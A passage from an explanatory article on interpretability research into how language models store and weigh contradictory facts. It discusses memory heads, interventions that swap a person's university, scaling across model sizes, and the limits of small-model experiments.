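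The experiments on heads mostly scored the answer to a single question, so they did not test the last part of the working definition, which is use in other tasks. A researcher could switch Cavalli's university inside the model and then ask who his fellow students were, or which of two people attended the same university as he did. If those answers changed too, the intervention would have altered something the model uses in reasoning, and not just the name it produces after "University of".

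### From small models to large ones

The largest model in the biography study had 4 billion parameters, and the largest in the research on memory and context heads had 13 billion. Some findings do hold across a range of sizes. For example, remembered and stated answers separated late in all the model families that *Memory vs. Context?* tested, up to 32 billion parameters.

Other findings varied with model size or family, so extrapolating from them is risky. Truth probes generalized better in more capable models, and the preference for newspaper style grew with model size. In the biography study, patching more heads stopped helping after about 2% of heads in Qwen3 4B and OPT 2.7B, but only after about 5% in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B. A list of memory heads for one model is therefore weak evidence of how another is organized.

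The models also learned the contradictions differently than they would in ordinary training. GPT-2 XL trained on the same few thousand biographies 40 times. In a large model's training data, contradictory claims are scattered among trillions of tokens, usually with many more sources on one side, and the model may end up clearly favoring one answer instead of giving both about equal weight.

Most of these experiments also examine how a model computes a single word, but many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. Such a model could recall both universities, compare them in writing and then choose one. Much of the conflict would then occur in its context, and a study of the final token would miss it.

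Small models are best suited to showing what is possible. Experiments on an eight-layer model can show that 1% of inconsistent training text can change how a model uses its context, but they can't show that this is why GPT-5.5 keeps or changes an answer. A useful next step would be to search the public training text of a model such as Pythia for facts that appear in two versions, then run the same interventions on these naturally occurring contradictions.
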